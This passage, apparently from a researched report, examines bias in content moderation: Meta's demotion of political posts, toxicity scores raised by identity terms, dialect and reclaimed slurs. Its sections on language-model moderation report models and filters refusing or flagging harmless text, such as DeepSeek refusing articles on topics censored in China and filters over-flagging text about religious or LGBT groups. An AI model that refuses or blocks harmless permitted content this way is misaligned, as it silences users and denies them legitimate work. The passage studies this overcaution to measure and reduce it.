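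Guerdan and colleagues describe some alternatives. Engineers need two independent facts to work out a and b. The report rate for any posts that are certain to be harmless gives b, and the rate for any that are certain to be harmful gives a. The average harm rate can replace either fact. A platform already knows its average report rate almost exactly, so it could combine that with the average harm rate from the labelled sample and a rough value for a to estimate b better.

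These shortcuts can fail undetected. When the researchers tried their method on real health and employment data with artificially altered labels, no group of people was certain to have the outcome. In the health data, the highest estimated chance was about 85%. Corrections that assumed certainty performed badly, and nobody could have discovered the problem from the altered labels alone. People probably report death threats more often than subtler harm, so a platform that treated death threats as its certain cases would overestimate *a*.

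The correction also assumes that a and b are constant within each topic. "Politics" covers both abortion and bin collections, and people surely don't report harmless posts about them equally often. Narrower topics would make the assumption more realistic but require more labels. Fifty topics with 10,000 posts each would need half a million labels.

Demotion can change the report rates, so a platform would need separate estimates for demoted posts and fresh samples from time to time. It would also need reviewers who can tell anger from harm, because the correction pulls scores towards the reviewers' decisions, including their mistakes.

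Meta would have much of the data it needs to estimate b if it recorded the topic of each post in its prevalence samples and whether anyone had reported the post.

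## Do systems that reduce conflict suppress politics as a topic?

If people report harmless political posts more readily than harmless cooking posts, a feed that penalizes predicted reports should show less politics. Facebook is the best-documented case, because Meta spent almost four years reducing political content there and some of its internal findings leaked. But a drop in political content can have at least three causes. A company may use a topic classifier, a model that identifies political posts so that the feed can treat them differently. A signal meant to reduce conflict may demote political posts the most, without anyone intending it. Or the feed may show less politics because people want less of it.

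The three causes should affect posts differently:

| Cause | A calm report on a budget vote | A furious row about a referee |
|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Loses reach | Keeps its reach |
| Conflict signal | Keeps most of its reach | Loses reach |
| Users' wishes | Loses reach among people who want less politics | Loses reach among people who dislike such rows |

### Facebook's tests, 2021 to 2022

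Three weeks after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that users didn't want "politics and fighting" to take over their experience, Social Media Today reported. His phrase combined a complaint about a topic with one about behavior.

Stepanov and Gupta, both product directors at Meta, kept a dated log of the changes for the company in *Political Content in Feeds*. In February 2021 the company began showing less political content to a small percentage of people in Canada, Brazil and Indonesia, and then in the United States. It exempted official government agencies and health authorities.

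In August Meta said that some of its tests now ranked political posts with less weight on predicted comments and shares and more weight on predicted negative feedback. In July 2022 it applied the lower weight on comments and shares worldwide. The July announcement didn't mention negative feedback, so it's unclear whether that change also went worldwide.

Owen (2021), writing for Nieman Lab, thought the change might make political discussion on Facebook a little more boring and a little less toxic. She pointed out that Facebook never reveals how it defines "political".

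The definition matters because the new weights applied only to posts that Meta's software had identified as political. In this invented example, a predicted like is worth 1 point and a predicted comment 5, and the new formula ignores comments on political posts:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm report on a tax bill | 6% | 0.5% | 0.085 | 0.060 |
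| Row about the tax bill | 4% | 4% | 0.240 | 0.040 |
| Soup recipe | 5% | 0.6% | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Row about a referee | 4% | 4% | 0.240 | 0.240 |

The political argument loses the most, so the change does reduce conflict. But the calm report also drops below the recipe, and the argument about the referee loses nothing. Facebook's change therefore combined a deliberate topic classifier with a conflict signal that counted only for posts classified as political.

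### The harsher demotion

In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents showing that Meta had gone further than its announcements suggested. Techdirt's *Incredibly, Facebook Is Still Figuring Out...* reprints long passages of the report. In late 2021 Zuckerberg and Meta's board considered a range of options and chose the most drastic, demoting posts on "sensitive" topics as much as possible. The company had also removed predicted comments and shares entirely from the ranking of civic posts (those about politics and public affairs), although it had announced only that it would put less emphasis on these predictions.

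Staff considered this approach "defensible" because it didn't censor viewpoints or rely on imprecise AI to demote content. That seems too generous, since software still had to classify posts as civic or not.

The results were poor. Viewership of established publishers such as Fox News and CNN fell more than viewership of outlets that users trusted less. Complaints about misinformation rose, donations through Facebook's fundraising tool fell in the first half of 2022, and people used Facebook less. The share of American users who thought Facebook was bad for politics stayed at around 60%.

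Secondhand reports differ on the size of the losses. According to the Washington Examiner's *Facebook muted political content despite ‘high and inefficient’ costs*, engagement with publishers like CNN and Fox News fell by 40% to 60%, while engagement with less trustworthy outlets rose. The company had tested the demotion in the United States and Canada and planned to extend it in the summer of 2022, but Zuckerberg ended it by the end of June.

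According to an internal presentation quoted by Techdirt, most users wanted at least as much civic content as they were getting. Their main complaints were about divisiveness and misinformation within it. Stepanov and Gupta cite Meta's own surveys, which found that people in the tests saw less content they didn't find valuable. These findings can both be true, because cutting political posts of every kind also cuts the ones people don't value. The surveys as Meta described them don't show how much people missed the posts they did value.

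The Washington Times (2023) reported that a Meta spokeswoman defended the company's approach, saying that people had asked to see less politics overall while still being able to engage with it, and that Meta had done exactly that. Meta estimated that politics fell from 6% of what people viewed in their feeds around the 2020 election to less than 3%. Some of that drop would probably have happened anyway once the election was over.

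### Reactions to news and to everything else

Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, measured the change from outside the company. They collected 5.2 million posts that 40 American news organizations published between January 2016 and February 2025, and counted the reactions (likes, angry faces and so on) to each.

The researchers didn't choose the dates to compare in advance. They used software to find 11 points at which the pattern of reactions shifted, then looked for announcements and events nearby. A statistical model estimated the reactions to a typical post in each period, so that the largest outlets wouldn't dominate the result. These are some of the estimates:

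| Period | Reactions per news post |
|---|---|
| March 2018 to April 2020 | 1,551 |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| July 2021 to April 2022 | 1,793 |
| April to October 2022 | 1,185 |
| October 2022 to June 2023 | 845 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 |
| April to December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 |

Reactions fell by 78% from the 2020 election period to their low point. The election raised the starting level, but the drop is still very large, about 66%, when measured from the period before it.

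Reactions could also have fallen because people were losing interest in Facebook as a whole. To check, Talaga and colleagues collected 396,468 posts from 21 pages unrelated to news, including Walmart, Chipotle, Netflix and the National Football League. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which here compares two ratios:

effect = (news after ÷ news before) ÷ (non-news after ÷ non-news before)

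If reactions to both kinds of page rise or fall by the same proportion, the ratio is 1. Reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78% while reactions to news fell by 78%, so the ratio is 0.22 ÷ 1.78, or about 0.12. News posts got roughly an eighth of the reactions they would have had if reactions to them had also risen by 78%.

This calculation assumes that news would have followed the other pages if Meta had left the feed alone. Before 2021 the two groups moved roughly in proportion, and a statistical test found no significant difference between their trends (p = 0.42). But reactions to non-news pages later rose, perhaps because they had been unusually low in the starting period, which covers the first year of the pandemic, when restaurants closed and leagues suspended games. Demoting news also frees space in the feed for other pages, so the gap would overstate the harm to news.

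The researchers also looked for other explanations. Facebook's American user base was stable, the share of Americans who used it for news rose from 28% to 32%, visits to a subset of the outlets' websites held steady, and the outlets kept posting. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) supports the last point with a different sample, drawn from the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed. After the 2021 change, that sample had only 0.4% to 0.6% fewer political posts than forecast from earlier trends, and their share of all posts didn't change significantly.

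Zaman and colleagues conclude that the 2021 change probably had a negligible effect on how much politics users saw. Their data can't show this, because they record what pages posted, including posts the feed demoted, and not what the feed displayed.

The researchers also analyzed an earlier change, in 2018, when Facebook began to favor posts that started conversations. Over the following year, politics' share of posts from these pages ended up 15.5% higher than forecast. The researchers suggest that political posts survived the change because people discuss them. If so, Facebook had been promoting political posts for the arguments they started, and part of the apparent suppression after 2021 was the loss of that promotion.

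### What reactions can and can't measure

Talaga and colleagues checked reactions against view counts and treat reactions as a reasonable proxy for visibility. But reactions also depend on whether people who see a post respond to it. If the feed had shown a story only to the keenest readers, reactions would have fallen less than views. Reactions would also have fallen without any demotion if readers had grown tired of clicking the angry face.

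Matching drops to policies by date is also uncertain. Talaga and colleagues list 399 policy announcements over the period, about one every eight days, so almost any date will be close to one. They match the drop in April 2022 to Meta's announcements in May and July. The harsher demotion described by the Journal fits the date at least as well, since Facebook was testing it on Americans in the first half of that year, but reactions didn't recover after Zuckerberg ended it in June.

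The comparison with Walmart and Netflix makes a general decline in Facebook use an unlikely explanation. But it can't show whether a topic classifier or a conflict signal was responsible, because news posts are both more political than company posts and more likely to start arguments.

### Which outlets lost most

Talaga and colleagues found that low-quality outlets lost the most, while the Journal's documents indicated that high-quality outlets did. Part of the disagreement comes from how outlets were labeled. Facebook counted Fox News and CNN as high-quality publishers. Talaga and colleagues combined several expert ratings into one score, which put Fox News in the lowest of three tiers and CNN in the middle one. A drop in Fox News's audience would therefore count as a loss for high-quality news under Facebook's labels and for low-quality news under the study's.

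The starting points also differ. Around the 2020 election, low-quality outlets received the most reactions per post, so their reactions could drop further. By 2023, all three tiers received about the same number. The Talaga study covers only 40 prominent organizations, so it provides little evidence about obscure sites, which may have gained readers.

The two accounts may also differ because they describe different methods, though nobody has tested this explanation. Ignoring predicted comments should hurt provocative outlets most, because they get more of their score from comments. Demoting every post on a sensitive topic should hurt outlets that cover such topics all day, which is how Techdirt explains established publishers' losses. Low-quality outlets could therefore have lost most over four years even if established ones lost most during the harsh test in early 2022.

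### Instagram and Threads

In February 2024, Meta said it would no longer proactively recommend political posts on Instagram and Threads, its text-based app, according to Sherwood News. The Markup (2024) showed professional users how to use Instagram's "Account status" page to check whether Meta had flagged their posts as political and stopped recommending them. This is the most direct public evidence that a platform used a classifier to flag posts by topic, regardless of whether anyone had quarrelled under them.

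It's harder to say how much reach people lost. Accountable Tech's *Meta’s Political Content Limit Causes 65% Drop in Reach for Prominent Accounts* (2024) reported that average reach per post fell by 65% between 8 March and 24 May 2024. The advocacy group had asked for viewing figures from five accounts, including Hillary Clinton's and the Human Rights Campaign's. Fortune (2024) described the accounts as progressive and put their combined following at 13.5 million.

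Accountable Tech compared the accounts' reach before, during and after the change. A quieter news season or a run of less interesting posts could produce the same pattern, and because the study covered only five progressive accounts, it can't show whether conservative ones lost as much reach. A stronger study would also have tracked cooking and sports accounts of similar size over the same weeks.

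### After the reversal

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that people who wanted to see more political content could do so on all three platforms. If its earlier policy had been suppressing political content, political and news posts should then have recovered.

On Facebook itself, they did. Nicholson (2025) reported in *Facebook engagement has exploded for news publishers in 2025* that engagement with 50 publishers tripled between the first quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while they posted about as often as before. In February, Fox News had its best month on the site in years, according to Sherwood News. Talaga and colleagues also found that reactions nearly doubled, although only low- and medium-quality outlets gained.

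The evidence on visits to publishers' own sites is mixed:

- Press Gazette (2025) looked at 68 of the world's largest news sites and found that Facebook's share of their desktop visits from social media had risen at 75% of them in a year. A share can rise because other networks send fewer readers.
- Digiday's *Some news publishers see resurgence of Facebook referral traffic* quoted one publishing executive whose Facebook revenue and traffic were up about 30% from their low point in November 2024.
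- Digiday's *Traffic referrals from Threads surge for some publishers this year* reported gains from Threads as well.
- Media Operator's *Meta’s Content Policy Reversal Makes Almost No Difference for News Pubs* found that the Boston Globe and Dow Jones had seen no change.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because people can react to a headline without leaving Facebook to read the story.

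The timing makes it hard to credit Meta's announcement with the recovery. Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, and political news usually gets more attention around a change of president. Talaga and colleagues used software to date the upturn to 9 December 2024, a month before the announcement, although the margin of error runs from 11 November to 12 January and so includes the announcement. The post-election news may have started the recovery before Meta changed anything.

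### Evidence that could separate the causes

The Facebook evidence makes it very likely that Meta's changes reduced the reach of political news. This was at least partly deliberate, since the company announced that it was treating political posts differently, so the Facebook case can't show whether a conflict signal alone would have suppressed politics. The Hacker News penalty on stories with more comments than votes is a better test because it ignores the topic, but the only public count of its effect on social issues covers a few dozen headlines.

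Meta could test this by randomly assigning users to four groups. One would get the normal feed, one a feed that demotes political posts, one a feed with a heavier penalty for predicted negative feedback on every topic, and one a feed with both changes. If the third group saw less politics than the first, the penalty alone would be enough to suppress it. Comparing calm and angry political posts within the third group would show whether the penalty reduced political posts in general or mainly the angry ones.

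Researchers would have to let users choose in order to find out what they want. Since September 2024, Facebook has offered a setting that can increase how much political content people see. The number of people who change it would help show what users want, though many never touch their settings and so would keep Meta's default.

### TikTok and the danger of counting too much

Other platforms also limit politics by policy. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of how platforms handled the 2024 European elections, reports that TikTok severely limited political content and banned political advertising. LinkedIn and Pinterest already had policies that significantly limited political content, and told regulators that their users didn't come for it. That preference may partly result from the policies, since a platform that shows little politics will attract people who don't want it.

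Many TikTok users suspect that the platform secretly hides one side of an argument. Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, tested this with 67 accounts that took opposing sides on Donald Trump, immigration enforcement, or Israel and Palestine. For most of April 2026, they recorded the view counts of 2,753 videos every hour and divided each count by the account's follower count.

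The researchers found no significant gap between pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian videos when they reduced each account to a single value (p = 0.81). Treating every hourly reading as separate evidence had given a p-value of about 10^−146, but a video that has 50,000 views at noon will have roughly 50,000 at one o'clock, so the second reading adds almost no new evidence. There was no significant gap on the other two topics either.

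To show how misleading the hourly method was, they assigned accounts to sides at random, which removes any real effect of viewpoint. They still found a significant difference 95% of the time with the hourly method, compared with about 4% with the method that counted each account once.

The study rules out only fairly large differences, because each comparison involved 11 to 31 accounts. It also compares one political side with the other, so it would show no difference if TikTok demoted all politics equally. Its result is therefore compatible with TikTok's stated limits on political content.

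### Political topics in language-model moderation

Researchers can give several language models the same text, which is rarely possible with a live feed. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles on 421 social issues and ran the same articles through OpenAI's moderation filter. Overall, the systems refused or flagged between 1.2% and 3.9% of the text.

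The clearest difference was in articles about subjects that are heavily censored in China. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused about 31% of them, while GPT-5 refused 0.4%. Since both models were given the same articles, the wording can't explain the gap. Deliberate policy is the most likely cause, because Chinese law requires AI companies to make their output reflect "core socialist values".

Other apparent political bias in the study is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1 refused articles about American political figures more than any other category, but in the first round 103 of its 166 refusals cited length as the reason, and articles about presidents tend to be long. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the Chinese topics more than any others, usually for violence. It also flagged descriptions of police dramas, so it may have been reacting to accounts of killing rather than to politics.

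Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of topic more cleanly by putting a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, such as a statement that someone had made the comment in a discussion about politics. The models wrongly flagged more comments as toxic after the political introduction than after a neutral one. The share rose by 0.26 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.90 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, or between 13 and 45 more comments out of 5,000.

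An introduction mentioning the workplace had a smaller effect on both GPT models and lowered Llama's flagging rate. In all three models, mentioning Republicans raised the rate more than mentioning Democrats did. These effects are small. Some of the extra flags may be reasonable, because the human annotators judged the comments without the introductions, and "Yes you are" is more likely to be an insult in a political argument than in a casual chat.

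## Why do words for identity groups raise toxicity scores?

Jigsaw's early toxicity models gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) traced the mistake to the models' training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

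Bayes' rule turns those two figures into the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic:

P(toxic, given "gay") = P("gay", given toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P("gay")

In a test sample from the same collection, 9.6% of comments were toxic, so the answer is 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005, or about 58%. The same sum gives rough estimates for other words:

| Word | Share of toxic comments with the word | Share of all comments with the word | Estimated chance that a comment with the word is toxic |
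|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 9% |

The word "gay" appeared in about 640 training comments, of which only about 270 were harmless, so a model that called every one of them toxic would have been right more often than wrong. The models could in principle use the surrounding words, but with so few harmless examples, doing so would have improved their accuracy only a little. Toxic comments also tended to be short, which further raised the score of a five-word sentence like "I am a gay man".

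As with the tweets about football commentators, this can happen even if every label is correct, because the raters judged whole comments and the model learned to associate a single word in them with toxicity.

### Adding harmless examples

To measure the problem, Dixon's team wrote sentence templates and filled the gaps with about fifty identity terms. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" is harmless with any of the terms, while "___ people are gross and universally terrible" is toxic. The templates produced 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Sentences from the same template differ only in the identity term, so any difference in their scores must come from that term.

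The researchers corrected this by giving the model more harmless examples of the affected words. They added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, enough to bring the toxic share of each word's examples down to the average, and they balanced short and long passages separately. Balancing "gay" alone would have taken about 3,200 passages, based on the figures above. The researchers didn't label the new passages because they assumed that encyclopaedia text was harmless. They checked 1,000 examples and found that 99.5% were harmless.

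They compared this model with the original and with a control model whose training data included 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles. AUC in the table is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment above a randomly chosen harmless one. The last two rows add up how far each word's error rate is from the overall rate, scaled so that the original model's total is 100.

| | Original | Random passages added | Chosen passages added |
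|---|---|---|---|
| AUC on ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on template sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Differences in false positive rates | 100 | 105 | 71 |
| Differences in false negative rates | 100 | 100 | 84 |

The chosen passages reduced the differences in false positives by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. The random passages didn't help, so extra data alone didn't cause the improvement. Still, most of the difference between words remained. Someone must also list the affected words in advance, so the method doesn't help groups missing from the list.

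Dixon and colleagues point out that the same bias can have opposite effects depending on how a site uses the scores. If the site deletes high-scoring comments, people who write about being gay lose their comments. If it reviews every comment before publication and starts with the highest scores, their comments may appear sooner than others.

### Harmless mentions against harmful posts

A single accuracy figure can hide this kind of bias. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, proposed computing AUC separately for different pairs of comments. Suppose a model gives eight invented comments these scores:

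| | Harmless | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions gay people | 0.40, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.95 |
| Doesn't mention them | 0.05, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.75 |

Within each row, every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one. So the AUC for comments that mention gay people, which Borkan's team call the subgroup AUC, is a perfect 1.

The bias appears when we compare harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. The harmless comment at 0.40 scores below both toxic ones, but the harmless comment at 0.70 scores above the toxic one at 0.50. The model therefore ranks three of the four pairs correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.75. This measure is called BPSN, for "background positive, subgroup negative", and a low value is a sign of false positives. If a site deleted everything above 0.6, it would remove the harmless comment about gay people that scored 0.70 and keep the toxic comment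 about something else that scored 0.50.

The reverse comparison, BNSP, compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless ones that don't. A low value suggests false negatives, but in this example it is 1. The average equality gap compares harmless comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. It is 0 if the two sets of scores are alike and 0.5 if every comment in the first set scores higher than every comment in the second, as in this example.

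Borkan and colleagues applied these measures to two versions of Perspective, the first and the sixth, which Jigsaw had built using the harmless-example method. On the template sentences, BPSN changed as follows:

| Word | First version | Sixth version |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The first version usually gave a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" a higher score than a toxic sentence without it. The sixth version did much better, but the average equality gap for harmless sentences with "gay" only fell from 0.48 to 0.47. Those sentences still scored higher than nearly all other harmless ones, though they did not often score higher than toxic ones.

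The sixth version improved for most groups on real comments under 100 characters. It did not improve on comments about Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. The two versions differed much less across comments of all lengths, probably because Jigsaw had mainly added short examples.

### The information in a mention

Not all of this is necessarily bias. People do attack some groups more than others, so a comment that mentions one of those groups may be more likely to be abusive, and a model could reasonably give it a higher score. Borkan's team had crowd workers label 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity, and a subset of 450,000 for the identities they mentioned. Overall, 8% were toxic, compared with 14% of comments that mentioned women, 21% of those that mentioned transgender people and 28% of those that mentioned homosexual people.

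A model could use this information without making the mistakes described above. In odds, 28% is about 4.6 times as high as 8%. Assume the mention is independent of the other evidence in the comment. If the rest of the comment suggests a 10% chance that it is toxic, the mention raises that chance to about 34%, which might reasonably send the comment to a reviewer. But if the rest is plainly harmless, with a 0.1% chance of being toxic, the mention raises it to only about 0.5%. The difference between the two rates, though real, therefore can't justify a high score for "I am a gay man".

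The 28% may also be too high, because raters may have reacted to the subject. The figure for comments mentioning heterosexual people was 23%, so much of the effect may come from arguments about sexuality in general.

*The Google Perspective API and minority discrimination*, a small undated project, gives some support to both sides. Researchers collected about 100,000 tweets with hashtags that usually express support for gay people, women, Black people or body positivity. From each of the four sets, they read 100 random tweets and the 100 that Perspective scored highest. Fewer than 10% of the random tweets opposed the cause, compared with 16% to 35% of the highest-scoring ones. The scores helped to find hostile tweets, but 42% to 74% of the highest-scoring tweets were supportive.

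Some of those supportive tweets contained swearing, which is rude even when aimed at racism, so Perspective may have scored them correctly under its definition of toxicity.

Raising a comment's toxicity score because it mentions an identity group is partly unfair, even when the adjustment is statistically accurate. Roughly 72% of the comments about homosexual people were harmless, and many of the people who write such comments are presumably gay, so the adjustment penalizes them for what others write about them.

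### Names, nationalities and drag queens

Names of individual people can pick up associations too. In *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019), a toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90. The same sentence scored 0.80 with Katy Perry's name, 0.74 with Taylor Swift's and 0.69 with Rihanna's. All four sentences express the same hostility, but a site with a threshold of 0.75 would flag only the ones about Timberlake and Perry.

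In 2020 the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch tested 198 phrases in English, French and German. Its article *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* reported that Perspective gave "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" a score of 32%, but only 3% when "French man" replaced "Black woman". Both sentences are harmless. Because the replacement changed both "Black" and "woman", the comparison can't show which word affected the score more.

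A score of 0.32 would not have led to removal on most sites. Nextdoor's later trial, for example, hid posts at 0.70 and above. But a harmless two-sentence comment ending "as a gay man" scored above that threshold in German, at 0.71, compared with 0.30 in English and 0.05 in French. AlgorithmWatch suspected that the languages had different training data, which fits the explanation from word counts. If the word itself carried a fixed amount of information about abuse, its effect shouldn't vary that much between languages.

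In 2021 Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran Perspective on drag queens' tweets and found that many of their accounts scored as more toxic than those of Donald Trump and several white nationalists. Drag queens often greet one another with mock insults. The words themselves are rude, so adding harmless sentences about drag queens to the training data might not help much. The model would need context showing that the speaker and the target are friends, but Perspective scored one tweet at a time.

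### When people describe racism

Suppose a woman writes on a neighbourhood site, "A man at the bus stop told my nine-year-old to go back to Africa." Her post contains a racist remark, but she is reporting harm to her son. People who find the post upsetting could flag it for removal, and so could a model that rates it as similar to racist posts.

In *People who share encounters with racism are silenced online*, Lee, Gligoric and colleagues (2024) ran real posts from a neighbourhood social network through five widely used moderation systems, including then-recent large language models. All five disproportionately flagged posts in which people described being the target of racism.

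A model might flag a victim's post about racism because it mentions race or quotes abuse. The researchers found that people also disproportionately flagged these posts for removal, even though human readers can usually tell that the author is the victim.

This is the closest test so far of whether people and models mistake discomfort for harm. The posts are about harm and may well be unpleasant to read, especially for a neighbour who feels accused.

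Readers may also have had reasons other than discomfort. Some may have thought the posts were off-topic on a site where people look for plumbers and lost cats. If the guidelines ask people to keep the site friendly, others may have sincerely believed that an account of racism broke the rules.

Lee's team tested whether reframing the guidelines for flagging posts would change what people flag. It did, and people across the political spectrum silenced fewer of these posts. That is encouraging because earlier experiments found large differences between Democrats and Republicans in how readily they report posts, and a remedy that worked for only one party would leave much of the problem in place. The result also suggests that at least some of the original flagging came from how people understood their task rather than from a fixed dislike of the subject.

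The researchers also measured an effect that accuracy figures don't capture. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who merely saw a disclosure of racism being suppressed viewed the community, and their own place in it, more negatively. Removing the wrong posts may therefore drive people out of a discussion, which is what Jigsaw set out to prevent.

People and models err in the same direction, so a platform that trains its models on reports wouldn't catch the mistake by checking a model against user reports.

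The correction for unequal report rates described earlier could also miss this problem, unless the platform treated accounts of racism as a separate topic and had reviewers label a sample of them. Better guidelines would address the problem before anyone applies the mistaken label. A model trained on the resulting labels should make fewer of these mistakes, but that would need to be tested separately.

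### Moderation by language models

Companies now also use moderation software to filter what AI systems write. If someone asks a chatbot for a story about a Muslim family and the filter blocks it, nobody else sees the story, and no reader has complained about it.

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, measured how often filters wrongly block text about nine groups. For services that return a yes-or-no flag, their measure is

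suppression of group i = false positive rate for texts about group i ÷ false positive rate for all texts

A value of 2 means the service flags harmless text about the group twice as often as harmless text in general. For services that return scores, the researchers used the ratio of median scores instead.

The researchers tested Perspective, Google Cloud's moderation service, OpenAI's moderation filter, Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt. They used about 544,000 comments and other short texts, and nearly 24,000 longer texts, mostly plot summaries of films and television episodes. They labelled the plot summaries by age rating, since if a film is suitable for 13-year-olds, its summary should be too. An adult film can also have an innocent summary, but the measure only needs texts that are certainly harmless.

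These are the groups with the highest suppression values for each service:

| Service | Short texts | Longer texts |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective (scores) | LGBT, 1.58 | Men, 1.22 |
| Google Cloud (scores) | Non-Christian, 1.20 | Non-Christian, 3.58 |
| OpenAI (flags) | Non-Christian, 2.19 | Men, 5.05 |
| Llama Guard (flags) | White, 2.33 | Non-Christian, 2.35 |

Claude's highest value on the longer texts was 2.96, for men, and it wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts about them. OpenAI's value for men was higher, but its filter wrongly flagged only about 3% of harmless longer texts overall, so its rate for men was around 15%.

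Text about men and White people, like text about minorities, was flagged more often, but most services showed no such effect for text about straight people. Many of the wrongly flagged plots contained shootings and other violence, so the result for men may partly reflect the violence that happens to men in films.

The effect was clearest for text about non-Christian religions. In a statistical model that controlled for text length and the other identity tags, the odds of a wrong flag for such text were 3.1 times as high with OpenAI's filter, 3.8 times as high with Claude and 5.4 times as high with Llama Guard. For text about LGBT people, the odds were about 1.7 times as high with OpenAI's filter and twice as high with Llama Guard, while Claude showed no significant effect.

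Proebsting and colleagues also found that the reasons for the flags followed stereotypes. The services that gave reasons were more likely to flag text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. Among the short texts, politics appeared in 42 of 50 wrongly flagged by OpenAI's filter and 35 of 50 wrongly flagged by Claude, compared with 6 of 50 for Perspective. The researchers didn't report how common politics was among harmless texts that passed, so we can't tell from these counts whether politics caused the flags.

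OpenAI had trained its filter on template sentences similar to Dixon's, and on sentences of this kind the filter's suppression value was at or near 0 for seven of the nine groups. But the value was 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. Perspective's value for LGBT people was 3.6, even though Jigsaw had been working on this problem since 2017.

### Slurs in friendly sentences

Slurs are a harder case than words like "gay", because they are usually abusive. Fasching and Lelkes generated 1.3 million sentences, a minority of them neutral or positive, and ran them through seven systems, which PsyPost lists as OpenAI's and Mistral's moderation tools, Perspective, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation tool treated a slur as harmful even in a sentence calling all members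 of the group great people. Other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment.

Mistral's tool and Claude may have been right. Praise that uses a slur can still be insulting when it comes from someone outside the group, and the sentence alone doesn't show who is speaking.

In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) used 300 posts containing the n-word, an anti-gay slur or a sexist slur, taken from the dataset behind *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026). At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post, assuming that its author belonged to the group. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, for example to express pride or friendship.

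None of the eight language-model systems agreed reliably with the majority of these annotators. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Overall, kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was highest for the sexist slur and lowest for the n-word, where only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation tool did better, both with extra definitions in the prompt.

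WildGuard did worst, flagging every reclaimed post, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because its developers built it to check requests to chatbots. The models may also have had less information than the annotators. If the prompt didn't tell the models to assume that the author belonged to the group, that omission accounts for some of the disagreement. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 are also well behind the best models of late 2026, which may judge context better.

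Written instructions helped some systems. Definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use improved the results for GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made them worse for Llama 3 and WildChat. Adding a line to ShieldGemma's policy stating that reclaimed language is not a violation raised its F1 score for identifying reclaimed posts from 0.45 to 0.64.

Chance and Chang attribute that gain to a general drop in ShieldGemma's scores rather than better judgement. The average estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests to me that the instruction helped the model tell the two apart a little. But it also made the model more lenient towards real abuse, so a platform that added the same instruction would have to check how many more attacks it was letting through.

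## Why are some dialects and languages flagged more often?

A comment that names no group can still get a high toxicity score because of the way it is written. African American English (AAE) is a variety of English spoken by many Black Americans, with its own consistent grammar and vocabulary. In AAE, "his ass" can mean "him". Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) showed in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%.

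Research on dialect mostly measures scores and errors on old posts or test sentences, rather than removals. A high score can be correct, and a post scored wrongly may not be removed.

### Two studies from 2019

Sap's team first examined two collections of tweets often used to train hate speech classifiers. Crowd workers had sorted about 25,000 tweets in the 2017 collection into hate speech, offensive language and neither, and about 100,000 in the 2018 collection into hateful, abusive, spam and normal. In both, workers tended to give worse labels to tweets whose wording resembled AAE. The correlation between such wording and the label was 0.42 for "offensive" in the first collection and 0.35 for "abusive" in the second.

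The researchers trained a classifier on each collection and compared its output with the workers' labels on tweets it hadn't seen. "White-aligned" tweets use wording typical of white Americans.

| Mistake | AAE | White-aligned |
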